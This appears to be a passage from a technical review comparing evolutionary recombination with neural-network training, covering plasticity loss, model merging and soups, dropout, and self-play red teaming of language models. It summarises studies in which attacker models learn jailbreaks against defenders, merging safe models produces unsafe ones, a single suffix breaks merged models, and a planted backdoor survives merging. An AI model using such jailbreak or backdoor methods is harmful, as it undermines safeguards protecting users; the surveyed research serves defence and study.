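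The group's *Nature* paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), added a test that starts with five classes of CIFAR-100 photographs and adds five more at a time. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Forgetting could not explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old classes too. The reversal looks like recombination's early lead and later deficit, but nothing in this experiment recombines, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the causes are similar.

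A network can get stuck even when its task doesn't change. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Its training data still changed, though, because they depended on how it walked.

Language models provide a cleaner case. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) at a time. At regular intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly it learned. Models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, all eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The number of language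 blocks before the decline began was roughly

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula puts the start at about 1.8 trillion tokens.

Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages. The one with 27 million parameters took 475 billion tokens of the mixture to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. This suggests that abrupt changes speed up the decline but are not its only cause.

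Updating a defence usually involves far less training than this. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, for 20 passes each. Later tasks became only mildly harder to learn.

### Traps that survive a new task

A small example, simplified from Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, shows how the solution to one task can be a bad starting point for the next. Part of a network multiplies its input by a weight $u$, replaces any negative result with 0, and multiplies what is left by a weight $v$. The first task does not need this part, so it is solved whether the weights are large or zero. The second task requires an output of 1 for an input of 1. For $u \ge 0$, the loss and its gradient are

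$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-uv)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} = -(1-uv)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = -(1-uv)\,u$$

If both weights are 0.001, both parts of the gradient are about 0.001 in size and learning starts very slowly. If both weights are 0, the gradient is 0 and gradient descent never changes the weights, although $u = v = 1$ would solve the task.

This point is not a local minimum, because raising both weights together lowers the loss. Changing only one weight leaves the loss unchanged, whereas changing only one gene in the two-gene trap did harm, which created a valley. A random nudge that makes both weights slightly positive is enough to leave this flat spot.

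Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, define such traps for networks in general. A trap is a region $M$ of the parameter space in which the gradient never points out of the region:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) \in T_\theta M \quad \text{for every } \theta \in M$$

where $T_\theta M$ contains the directions that stay within $M$. They prove that two things can create a trap.

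A unit is frozen if its inputs always put it on the flat part of its response curve. Slight changes to its incoming weights then have no effect, so their gradient is zero and they stay as they are. Cloned units give identical outputs and receive identical error signals. In the simplest case their weights are identical too, and training keeps them identical. If 100 units in a layer form 50 identical pairs, the layer can do no more than one with 50 units.

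Clones stay identical whatever data the network is trained on, including data from a new task. A frozen unit can recover only if new inputs happen to move it off the flat part of its activation curve. These traps are part of the network, so they remain when the task changes. This is the main difference from a population trapped on a local peak, since the peak is part of the landscape and usually disappears when the landscape changes.

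Joudaki and colleagues tested the theory by widening trained networks with copies of their own units. Ordinary gradient descent left the copies identical. In simple networks, a single step with random noise 1 per cent as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them, but vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, did not move far from the trap. In another experiment, networks learned 40 image tasks in a row, and frozen or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell. The theory suggests this happens because networks trained on a fixed task tend to compress what they learn into fewer distinct features, which helps them handle new examples of that task but pushes them towards the traps.

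Frozen and cloned units cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the units in one layer of their 53-million-parameter model had become nearly inactive. Yet the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity, showed no increase in inactive units after the fifth rotation. Large weights and abnormal attention patterns did not consistently match the decline either. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that several mechanisms act independently, so a remedy for one can leave another in place. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) notes that measures of the variety of a network's internal features can mispredict how well it will learn.

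### Replacing units as a supply of mutations

Dohare and colleagues restored plasticity with continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training plus the regular replacement of a few little-used units. A running score $q_i$ estimates how much unit $i$ contributes:

$$q_i \leftarrow 0.99\, q_i + 0.01\, |h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's current output and the $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. The units with the lowest scores get new random incoming weights, and their outgoing weights are set to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the example with $u$ and $v$, this would set $v$ to 0 and give $u$ a random value. If that value is positive, $v$ has a gradient again and learning can start.

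The method rarely replaces units. In the CIFAR-100 test, the last hidden layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000 per step, or about one new unit every 200 steps. That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. In the test with pairs of objects, the method kept working for 5,000 tasks. So did L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and Shrink and Perturb (which combines such a penalty with small random changes to all weights).

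Dohare and colleagues compare the method to variation and selection in evolution. Like mutation, it keeps adding random variants that training can build on, but it targets the least useful units. It also protects new units from replacement, for 1,000 steps in the CIFAR-100 test, while a rare new genotype in a recombining population has no such protection.

Loss of plasticity is a poor match for trapping because a supply of random variation prevents it, whereas a steady supply of mutants did not keep Nowak and colleagues' recombining populations from getting trapped. Loss of plasticity more closely resembles what happened to Mehta and colleagues' population without mutation, which ran out of genetic variety. An ordinary network gets most of its variety from its random initial weights, and training gradually uses that variety up.

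Other remedies sometimes help networks more than random change does. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) compared many methods and found that changing the parameters at random tended to help less than normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network within a steady range. But in Dohare and colleagues' tests, normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that making the training steps effectively larger again can also restore much of a network's ability to learn new features. The best remedy seems to depend on the network and the task.

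### Gradual and abrupt change

Most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether this abruptness causes the loss of plasticity. They gave 5,120 MNIST images random labels, let a small network memorise them in 240 passes, and then assigned new random labels. Without regularisation, the network's training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to the level of random guessing after 50 tasks. Each task got the same amount of training, so a lack of training time does not explain the fall.

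In the gradual version, 50 intermediate steps led from one set of labels to the next. The target for each image moved from its old label to an even spread over all ten classes and then to its new label. The network kept nearly perfect accuracy, apart from a minor loss after task 35. Fewer, larger steps protected it less. The even spread at the halfway point might help by making the network erase its old answers, but this cannot be the full explanation, because another version without that point also largely preserved plasticity. That version replaced a growing share of the old examples with new ones.

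Regularisation had mixed results under abrupt change. With L2 regularisation, ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, stayed close to perfect on two larger sets of photographs, but the small MNIST network declined as fast as it did without L2. L2 also failed on a text task that required learning a new cipher each time. A penalty on how much each layer can stretch its input worked on that task, as did Shrink and Perturb.

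Liu and Mou attribute the difference between gradual and abrupt change to local minima. An abrupt change can leave the parameters near a poor minimum of the new loss, while a gradual one lets them follow a good minimum as it moves. Their proof assumes that each step turns the old loss $f(x)$ into $f(Wx)$, where the matrix $W$ changes the parameters $x$ only slightly. With one parameter and $W = 1.02$, a minimum at 5 moves to about 4.9, and gradient descent can easily follow it.

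The experiments do not confirm that poor minima caused the decline. Liu and Mou found that the loss curved more sharply after abrupt changes, which makes training harder, but also that more units were inactive. A poor minimum alone would not explain why the fiftieth random labelling was so much harder to learn than the second, so something in the network must have got worse in between.

A new random labelling resembles a hard reset of the fitness landscape, because the new right answers are unrelated to the old ones. The gradual version is closer to the biological models with a steadily moving optimum, in which populations do not get trapped, than to a soft reset. In Liu and Mou's theory, the minima survive and move a little, whereas a soft reset removes most of the old local peaks.

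Under both kinds of reset, a redrawing frees a trapped population, which can then adapt as well as before because its mutation probability and recombination rate are fixed in the simulation. But each abrupt change can leave a network less able to learn. In that case, changing the attacks more often would not rescue a stuck defence and could make it worse.

Networks can also deteriorate when conditions change gradually. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation*, studied image classifiers that keep adjusting to new conditions, such as snow or blur, without correct labels. The classifiers' accuracy declined over long runs even when one condition blended smoothly into the next. Restoring the original parameters from time to time helped, but restoring them too early was harmful overall because the classifier lost what it had learned.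 These classifiers train on their own predictions, so part of the decline comes from accumulated mistakes and may not occur when a developer supplies correct labels.

### No direct test on a long sequence of attacks

Random labels are probably a harsher test than a sequence of attacks. According to *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, networks lose plasticity most reliably when the right answer for a given input changes and they have to overwrite what they learned. A new attack on an image classifier changes the image but not the right answer, since a warped photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Liu and Mou's test with scrambled pixels may be a closer comparison, because the images changed and the labels did not. In that test, the unregularised network's accuracy on new images dropped by only about 10 per cent over 100 tasks.

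No published experiment seems to have measured plasticity over a long sequence of attacks. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) adapts a model to attacks in stages, but deals with forgetting and overfitting to small numbers of examples. Dai and colleagues used only four attacks in a row, which may be too few for loss of plasticity to appear. On CIFAR-10, their fine-tuned model withstood the four attacks on an average of 58.9 per cent of images, compared with 54.5 per cent for the best model trained from scratch. Training from scratch did better on their other two datasets. Neither result isolates plasticity, because the fine-tuned models were also trained with the penalty on logits and on a different schedule.

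A direct test would be to train one model on dozens of attacks in turn and, at each change, to train a fresh model on the new attack for the same number of steps. Each fresh model would start from a network trained only on ordinary images. The old model might stop improving on one attack even though better parameters are known to exist. If it then learns to resist the next attack as well as the fresh model does, the obstacle was in the old loss landscape, as with a trapped population. If it falls further behind the fresh model with each new attack, it is losing plasticity. Repeating the test with continual backpropagation would show whether replacing a few units is enough to prevent that loss.

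## What recombination could mean for trained models

Continual backpropagation is a counterpart to mutation, whereas recombination brings together improvements that arose in different individuals. A developer with one model that withstands attack A and another that withstands attack B might similarly want a single model that withstands both. The techniques below all involve some kind of mixing, but they differ in whether they can produce such a model.

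| Technique | What the result inherits | What it mixes | Can it unite two separately found strengths in one model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | A blend of every parameter | Parameter values | Yes, if the models are compatible, though often in weaker form |
| Exchanging modules or adapters | Whole blocks of parameters | Blocks from different models | Yes, if the blocks work together |
| Ensemble | Every member, unchanged | Outputs | No, but the group as a whole may have both |
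| Dropout | Nothing from a second model | Subsets of one network's units | No |
| Combining known attacks | Nothing from a second model | Training examples | No, one model learns both defences itself |

### How two good networks can average to a useless one

Weight averaging combines several models into one, often called a model soup, by averaging their parameters. It can fail badly even in a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by a hidden weight, replaces a negative result with 0, and then multiplies by an output weight. The two weights are like $u$ and $v$ in the earlier example. The network adds the two units' outputs.

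| | Hidden weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | $x$ |
| Network B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | $x$ |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In A, the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. B swaps these roles, so averaging the two networks equally sets all the weights to 0. A mixture with a share $\lambda$ of B computes $(1-2\lambda)^2x$, so even 10 per cent of B shrinks the output to 64 per cent of its correct value. Further training can't repair the equal mixture, because the gradient is also 0 when all the weights are 0.

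Researchers measure such damage by the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

If the barrier is near zero, no mixture of the two models is much worse than the models themselves.

Swapping B's two units turns it into A, and averaging the two is then harmless. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, explain that reordering units never changes what a network computes, but averaging two copies with different orderings tends to meet a high loss barrier. To avoid this, *Git Re-Basin* (2022) matches the units of separately trained networks before averaging them. This can remove the barrier in wide networks, though it did not work early in training. *Do We Really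 Need Permutations?* (2025) found that making networks wide enough can remove the need for matching.

Units can also differ in scale. Multiplying a unit's hidden weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 doesn't change the network's output. But if both weights were originally 1, averaging the original and rescaled versions gives 5.5 and 0.55, which makes the unit's output about three times too large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some networks the error from averaging can be arbitrarily large.

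A shared starting model avoids most of these problems, because brief fine-tuning usually leaves each unit with roughly the same role and scale. If two models start from $\theta_0$ and training changes them by $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, their average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_A + \theta_B) = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_B$$

Averaging the weights of two models trained from the same starting model keeps everything they have in common but only half of each model's changes. In task arithmetic, which *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (2025) reviews, developers add these changes directly to the starting model. Adding both models' changes at full strength is closer than averaging to what happens when a child inherits two helpful mutations.

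Genes have fixed places on a chromosome, so recombination exchanges versions of the same gene. Separately trained networks have no common layout, which causes the cancellation in the example. A shared starting model provides one, but the two changes may still not work well together. If each change helps alone but the two do harm together, the cause is sign epistasis, as when recombination breaks up good gene combinations.

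Averaging also reduces variety in a way that recombination does not. In the simulations of Nowak and colleagues, a child gets each digit unchanged from one parent. If a developer replaced every model in a large collection with the average of two random ones, the variance of each parameter would halve, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of it would remain. Averaging many models at once can similarly dilute a trait that only one of them has. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a behaviour planted in one model still took effect in 92 per cent of tests after averaging two models, but never after averaging seven. The dilution was useful here, but it could equally remove a defence that only one model has.

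### Averaging classifiers trained against different attacks

*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether averaging can combine different defences. It used three attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs: the per-pixel attack ($\ell_\infty$), the total-change attack ($\ell_2$) and the $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of the changes and so can alter a few pixels a lot.

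They first trained a classifier against one attack for 200 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned copies of it against each of the other attacks for 10 passes and combined the three models without further training:

$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + w_3\theta_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$$

Changing the weights $w_i$ shifted robustness smoothly from one attack to another. The best mixture withstood all three attacks on 42.0 per cent of images, compared with 47.2 per cent for a model trained on the worst of the three attacks for each image. Averaging therefore combined the defences, but less well than joint training did. Joint training was clearly better for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$, the two most different attacks, and about as good as averaging for the other pairs.

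A mixture was sometimes more robust to an attack than the model specialised against it. A mixture, rather than the model fine-tuned against $\ell_2$ attacks, was the most robust to them. Mixing 90 per cent of the $\ell_\infty$ classifier with 10 per cent of its $\ell_2$ copy also gave more robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks than the $\ell_\infty$ classifier had alone. On ImageNet, the best weight for the $\ell_\infty$ classifier was above 1, which means subtracting some of the $\ell_2$ copy. Recombination can't do this, because a child can't inherit a negative amount of a gene.

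These gains may not come from combining separate strengths. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) tests whether a method using only one fine-tuned model can match a soup's robustness. If it can, some of the benefit of averaging must come from something other than mixing models.

Croce and colleagues also used averaging to adapt to new conditions. They took four classifiers, three robust to different attacks and one fine-tuned on ordinary images, and averaged them using 460 different sets of weights. They tested each mixture on eight image collections, which included sketches, corrupted photographs and images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. Using about 1,000 labelled images to choose the best mixture for each collection gave an average accuracy of 64.2 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent for the best single mixture. About 100 images were enough to choose a good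 mixture.

This adaptation is fast because it needs no training once the four models exist. But the new conditions were ordinary ImageNet photographs and natural changes, not attacks designed to defeat the soup. Croce and colleagues suggest fine-tuning further models as new attacks appear and adding them to the soup. That would come close to recombination in a changing environment, but their experiments did not include a sequence of new attacks.

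### Ensembles and combined attacks

An ensemble runs several models on the same input and combines their answers. Each model keeps its strengths, but the combined answer may not reflect them. For example, each of three models might withstand a different attack and fail under the other two. If the two models that fail under each attack agree on a wrong answer, a majority vote fails under all three attacks. Averaging the class probabilities works better if the model that withstands the attack is much more confident than the others.

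Like Lively's varied collection of clones, an ensemble has diversity without recombination, so it can serve as a control for the effect of mixing. Croce and colleagues' ensemble, which averaged the outputs of their four classifiers, was 60.0 per cent accurate on the eight image collections. The best single soup was slightly less accurate, at 59.5 per cent, but needed only a quarter of the computation. In this comparison, mixing the parameters improved on the ensemble's accuracy only when the mixture was adjusted to each collection.

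Developers can also mix the attacks, for example by warping an image and then changing its colours. Zhou and Hua's replay method, which sometimes blends two attacked images into one, does something similar. The recombination then happens in the model's environment rather than among models. One model learns to handle both attacks at once, so there are no separate defences to combine. The 47.2 per cent for joint training suggests this approach is better when all the attacks are known in advance, although that experiment did not combine attacks in one image.

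### Breeding and merging language models

Language models suit averaging because many of them are fine-tuned versions of the same starting model. They often differ only in an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, evolved a population of adapters from ten specialists. For parents with adapter weights $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ and accuracies $f_1$ and $f_2$, the child's adapter was

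$$\mathbf{w}_{child} = \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,\mathbf{w}_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,\mathbf{w}_2$$

If the parents scored 60 and 40 per cent, the child was a 60:40 blend. The method also added random noise to some weights as mutation and kept mostly the better models. With only 200 examples of each task, it improved accuracy by up to 54.8 per cent over the best starting model. Zhang and colleagues report that crossover contributed to this gain. The result resembles recombination's early lead on a fixed landscape.

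Exchanging whole adapters would be closer to biological recombination than blending them. In the routing defence of Wang, Wang and Qian, each attack has its own router, so a developer could in principle copy a router into another model with the same base and experts. The copied router would stay intact, like a block in the modular genome that Nowak and colleagues expect to avoid trapping. The receiving model would still need a way to identify which inputs require that router.

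Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, let the environment change as well. Their system, AC/DC, breeds models by merging and mutation while a larger model writes new tasks, making them harder or easier depending on how many current models succeed. The tasks therefore change in response to the models, as parasites change in response to their hosts.

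Coverage is the share of test questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Groups of eight evolved models had on average 2.0 per cent better coverage than one ordinary model that answered each question eight times. The gain over a much larger model was 10.2 per cent, but the larger model had only one try per question. These comparisons do not separate the effect of crossover from that of mutation and selection, so they can't show that crossover helped as the tasks changed.

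Merging can also damage robustness. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) merged a general language model with one specialised in mathematics. The merged model classified the sentiment of 92.8 per cent of sentences correctly, and 90.4 per cent under an attack that alters words. Merging the general model with a programming model instead gave an accuracy of only 10.6 per cent even without an attack, far worse than guessing between two answers. Choosing the mixing proportions at random restored much of its accuracy without an attack, raising it to 73.2 per cent, but accuracy under attack was still only 1.7 per cent.

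Safety training often survives merging, but not always. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), merged versions of Llama 2 still refused practically all openly harmful requests but inherited weaknesses from their shared starting model. The shared origin that makes models compatible can therefore leave them all open to the same attack. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that averaging a safety-trained model with its base model, which had no safety training, lowered the safety-trained model's scores on a test of toxic language. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers to preserve safety, but one of the merging rules tested made some models more harmful.

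Merging two safe models can produce an unsafe one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that harmful response rates rose from 1.9 per cent to as much as 85.4 per cent after merging, although this required models that someone had deliberately prepared. Most evaluations of safety-preserving merging use fixed tests, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), so they reveal little about how a merged model withstands attackers who adapt to it.

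### Dropout and genes that mix well

Dropout has a historical link to the theory of sex, although it involves only one network. For each training example, it leaves out each hidden unit with a probability of, typically, one half, so each unit has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of other units. After training, the network uses all its units but halves their outgoing weights to compensate. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) found that dropout reduced overfitting and lowered the error rate on ImageNet from 48.6 to 42.4 per cent.

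The biologist Adi Livnat and colleagues had proposed that sex does the same to genes. In their theory, selection in sexual populations favours gene versions with high mixability, which is their average fitness across all possible combinations with other genes. An invented example with two genes, each in three versions, follows the pattern of an illustration from the Simons Foundation (2010).

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Mixability |
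|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| A2 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.007 |
| A3 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.997 |

The fittest genotype is A1B1, and without sex it eventually takes over. If all nine genotypes start out equally common and recombine freely, A2 and B2 spread instead, because they do better on average.

Selection can favour the more mixable version of a gene even when only a small sample of the possible genotypes is present. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, simulated one generation of 2,000 individuals with 16 genes. When one version's mixability was 1.1 per cent higher than another's, it did better in 58 per cent of runs, although only 4.3 per cent of the possible genotypes had ever appeared. When the difference was at least 8 per cent and the effects of random reproduction were removed,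 the more mixable version did better in 98 to 100 per cent of runs.

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, name the theory as a motivation for their method and compare one conspiracy of fifty people with ten conspiracies of five. The large conspiracy can work if conditions stay the same and there is time to rehearse, but small ones are more likely to succeed when conditions change. If each person has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the conspiracy of fifty has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, and each conspiracy of five has a 59 per cent chance.

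This fits the idea that recombination helps when the environment changes, but the reported tests of dropout used fixed datasets, not changing attacks. Hinton and colleagues also suggest that sex helps evolution avoid dead ends where improvement requires coordinated changes to many genes, but the table shows that sex can also trap a population in a dead end. Once nearly the whole population is A2B2, a rare A1 has a fitness of 0.99 and disappears, although A1B1 would be fitter than A2B2. The population gets trapped even though all fitness values are within 3 per cent of 1, whereas Nowak and colleagues thought that weak selection might prevent trapping.

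### Recombination as a learning rule

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012) connected sex to a learning method called multiplicative weights in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, an early version of work they published in 2014. With this method, a learner spreads its weight over several options and, after each round, increases the weight of those that did better than average. In their account, each gene is a learner and its versions are the options. All genes receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness.

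Let $x_i$ be the share of the population with version $i$ of the first gene, and $y_j$ the share with version $j$ of the second. If all fitness values $w_{ij}$ lie between $1-s$ and $1+s$ for a very small $s$, the next generation's share is

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{1 + s\sum_j y_j \Delta_{ij}}{1 + s\bar{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}-1}{s}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the population's average of $\Delta_{ij}$. This is exactly the multiplicative-weights rule with learning rate $s$. In the example, A2's share rises from 33.33 to 33.52 per cent in the first generation, while A1's falls to 33.30 per cent.

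Besides weak selection, the result requires an infinite population that mates at random, no mutation, and genes that are inherited independently. The formula also assumes that the versions of different genes stay statistically independent in the population. In *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, Meir and Parkes (2015) point out that selection generally destroys this independence after one generation. They prove a version of the result without this assumption that holds for selection of any strength, as long as each gene's payoff reflects the versions of other genes it actually occurs with.

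They also correct the impression that the theorem guarantees high fitness. Multiplicative weights limits regret, the amount a learner could have gained by always choosing one option. For a gene with $n$ versions, and $s$ below one half, the population's average fitness over $T$ generations satisfies

$$\text{average fitness} \;\ge\; \text{average fitness of carriers of version } i \;-\; s^2 - \frac{\ln n}{T}$$

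With $s = 0.03$, three versions and 1,000 generations, the shortfall is at most 0.002. But regret measures only what one gene could gain by changing alone. At A2B2, neither gene can gain this way, so regret is zero even though A1B1 is fitter. Meir and Parkes conclude that the outcome can be as bad as the worst local peak. In their simulations with random fitness values, most populations did not end at the fittest genotype.

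The theorem does not guarantee lasting diversity either. Chastain and colleagues proved that there can be many equilibria in which a large share of gene versions survives. But Meir and Parkes cite a proof that, under weak selection, the population converges to a single genotype.

The guarantee is weaker still when the landscape changes, because it compares the population only with versions that stay the same throughout. If version A1 is best on half of the landscapes and A2 on the other half, keeping either one permanently may do no better than average, so low regret is easy to achieve. Chastain and colleagues show that convergence survives random noise in the fitness values, but this result doesn't cover the 2014 simulations, because it requires the noise to average out to zero around a fixed landscape and the simulations replace the landscape itself.

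## Diversity when attacker and defender train together

Averaging models can combine only the defences they already have, and models learn those defences from the attacks they train on. Developers therefore need varied attacks as well as varied models. Self-play is one way to produce many attacks. It trains an attacker model and a defender model together, each against the other's current version. If the defender learns to withstand the attacks used most often, the attacker should have to keep finding different ones, much as parasites that adapt to common hosts give rare hosts an advantage.

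The studies below mostly measure the variety of the attacks rather than that of the defended models. In this analogy the attacks are part of the environment, so varied attacks would make the environment richer but would not show that mixing defences helps.

### How self-play works

The attacker receives a goal, such as getting the defender to comply with a particular harmful request, and writes several attempts. The defender responds to each one, and a judge, usually a third model, decides which attempts succeeded. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker's successful attempts more likely and its failures less likely. The defender is trained to make the attacks fail, and the loop starts again. Most systems also train the defender on harmless requests, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

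In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat training an attacker and a defender together as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every prompt.

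In the proof, refusals score zero and harmful responses score below zero. The defender can score zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt produced a harmful response, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium. The guarantee depends on how accurately the judge scores responses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The proof also doesn't imply that attacks stay varied during training.

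### Why a reward for success narrows the attacks

Several of these systems use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same goal with one another. If attempt $i$ has the reward $r_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Four near-copies of one attack count as much as four completely different attacks. If all 16 succeed, every weight is zero, so an attacker with one reliable attack has no reason to look for a second.

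Small differences in success can compound over training. Suppose an attacker has two styles of attack, A and B, which succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time. If each update multiplied a style's share by its success rate, as selection multiplies a genotype's share by its fitness, A would grow from half of all attacks to 90 per cent in 12 updates. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but it also favours the more successful style.

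A defender that learns can counteract this. Suppose the success rate of each style falls by $k$ times that style's share, because the defender gets more practice against common attacks. If $x$ is A's share, the two styles do equally well when

$$0.6 - kx = 0.5 - k(1-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{0.05}{k}$$

With $k = 0.2$, A makes up 75 per cent of attacks and both styles succeed 45 per cent of the time. With $k$ below 0.1, A takes over completely, even though the defender keeps learning. In this example, a learning defender preserves variety only if it can lower the most common attack's success rate by more than that attack's original lead. If the defender learns with a delay, the shares may swing back and forth instead of settling, as happens in host–parasite cycles.

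### A moving defender that only delayed the narrowing

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs. Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. To measure how varied the attacks remained, Tava used attack diversity retention:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

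Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks written for the same harmful request $b$ after $u$ attacker updates, and $d_b(0)$ is its value for the untrained attacker. The distances come from an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.5 means half the spread is gone. The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the attacks kept getting more successful.

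To find the cause, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three versions of the training. In each iteration, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and earned a reward only for those that succeeded. In the first version, the defender was updated after every second iteration. In the second, the defender was frozen. The third was the same as the first, but the attacker learned at half the rate. The success rates in the table are for attacks on the original, untrained defender.

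| | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attack success, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attack success, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

After 12 iterations, the moving defender seemed to have preserved most of the attacks' diversity. The attacks had become more varied at first, with retention peaking at 1.14 in iteration 7. But after 24 iterations, retention with the moving and frozen defenders differed by only 0.03, which is within the margin of error. The moving defender had only delayed the drop below 0.75 by six iterations.

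The slower attacker kept more of its diversity, partly because it had learned less. When 50 to 60 per cent of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.71 for the slower attacker, 0.87 for the ordinary co-trained attacker and 0.64 for the attacker facing a frozen defender.

Tava's records suggest that the moving defender made so little difference because it barely learned to resist the attacks that had just worked. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. A new attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. If the defender had learned to resist recent successful attacks, this advantage should have shrunk after each defender update, but in the first 12 iterations of the co-trained version it was 14 points after an update and 13 points otherwise. This corresponds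 to $k$ close to zero in the example with two styles.

Meanwhile, one pattern came to dominate the co-trained attacker's training attacks. In the last four iterations, 83 to 88 per cent of them began with the same four words. Late in training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time and other attacks 52 per cent, so the attacker had stopped producing many attacks that worked nearly as well.

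The study's main weakness is that each version had only one run. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. In the three runs from the earlier study, which also had a moving defender, retention was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 iterations. Two of those runs had fallen below 0.75 no more than two iterations after the frozen version did, so a delay of six iterations may be unusually long.

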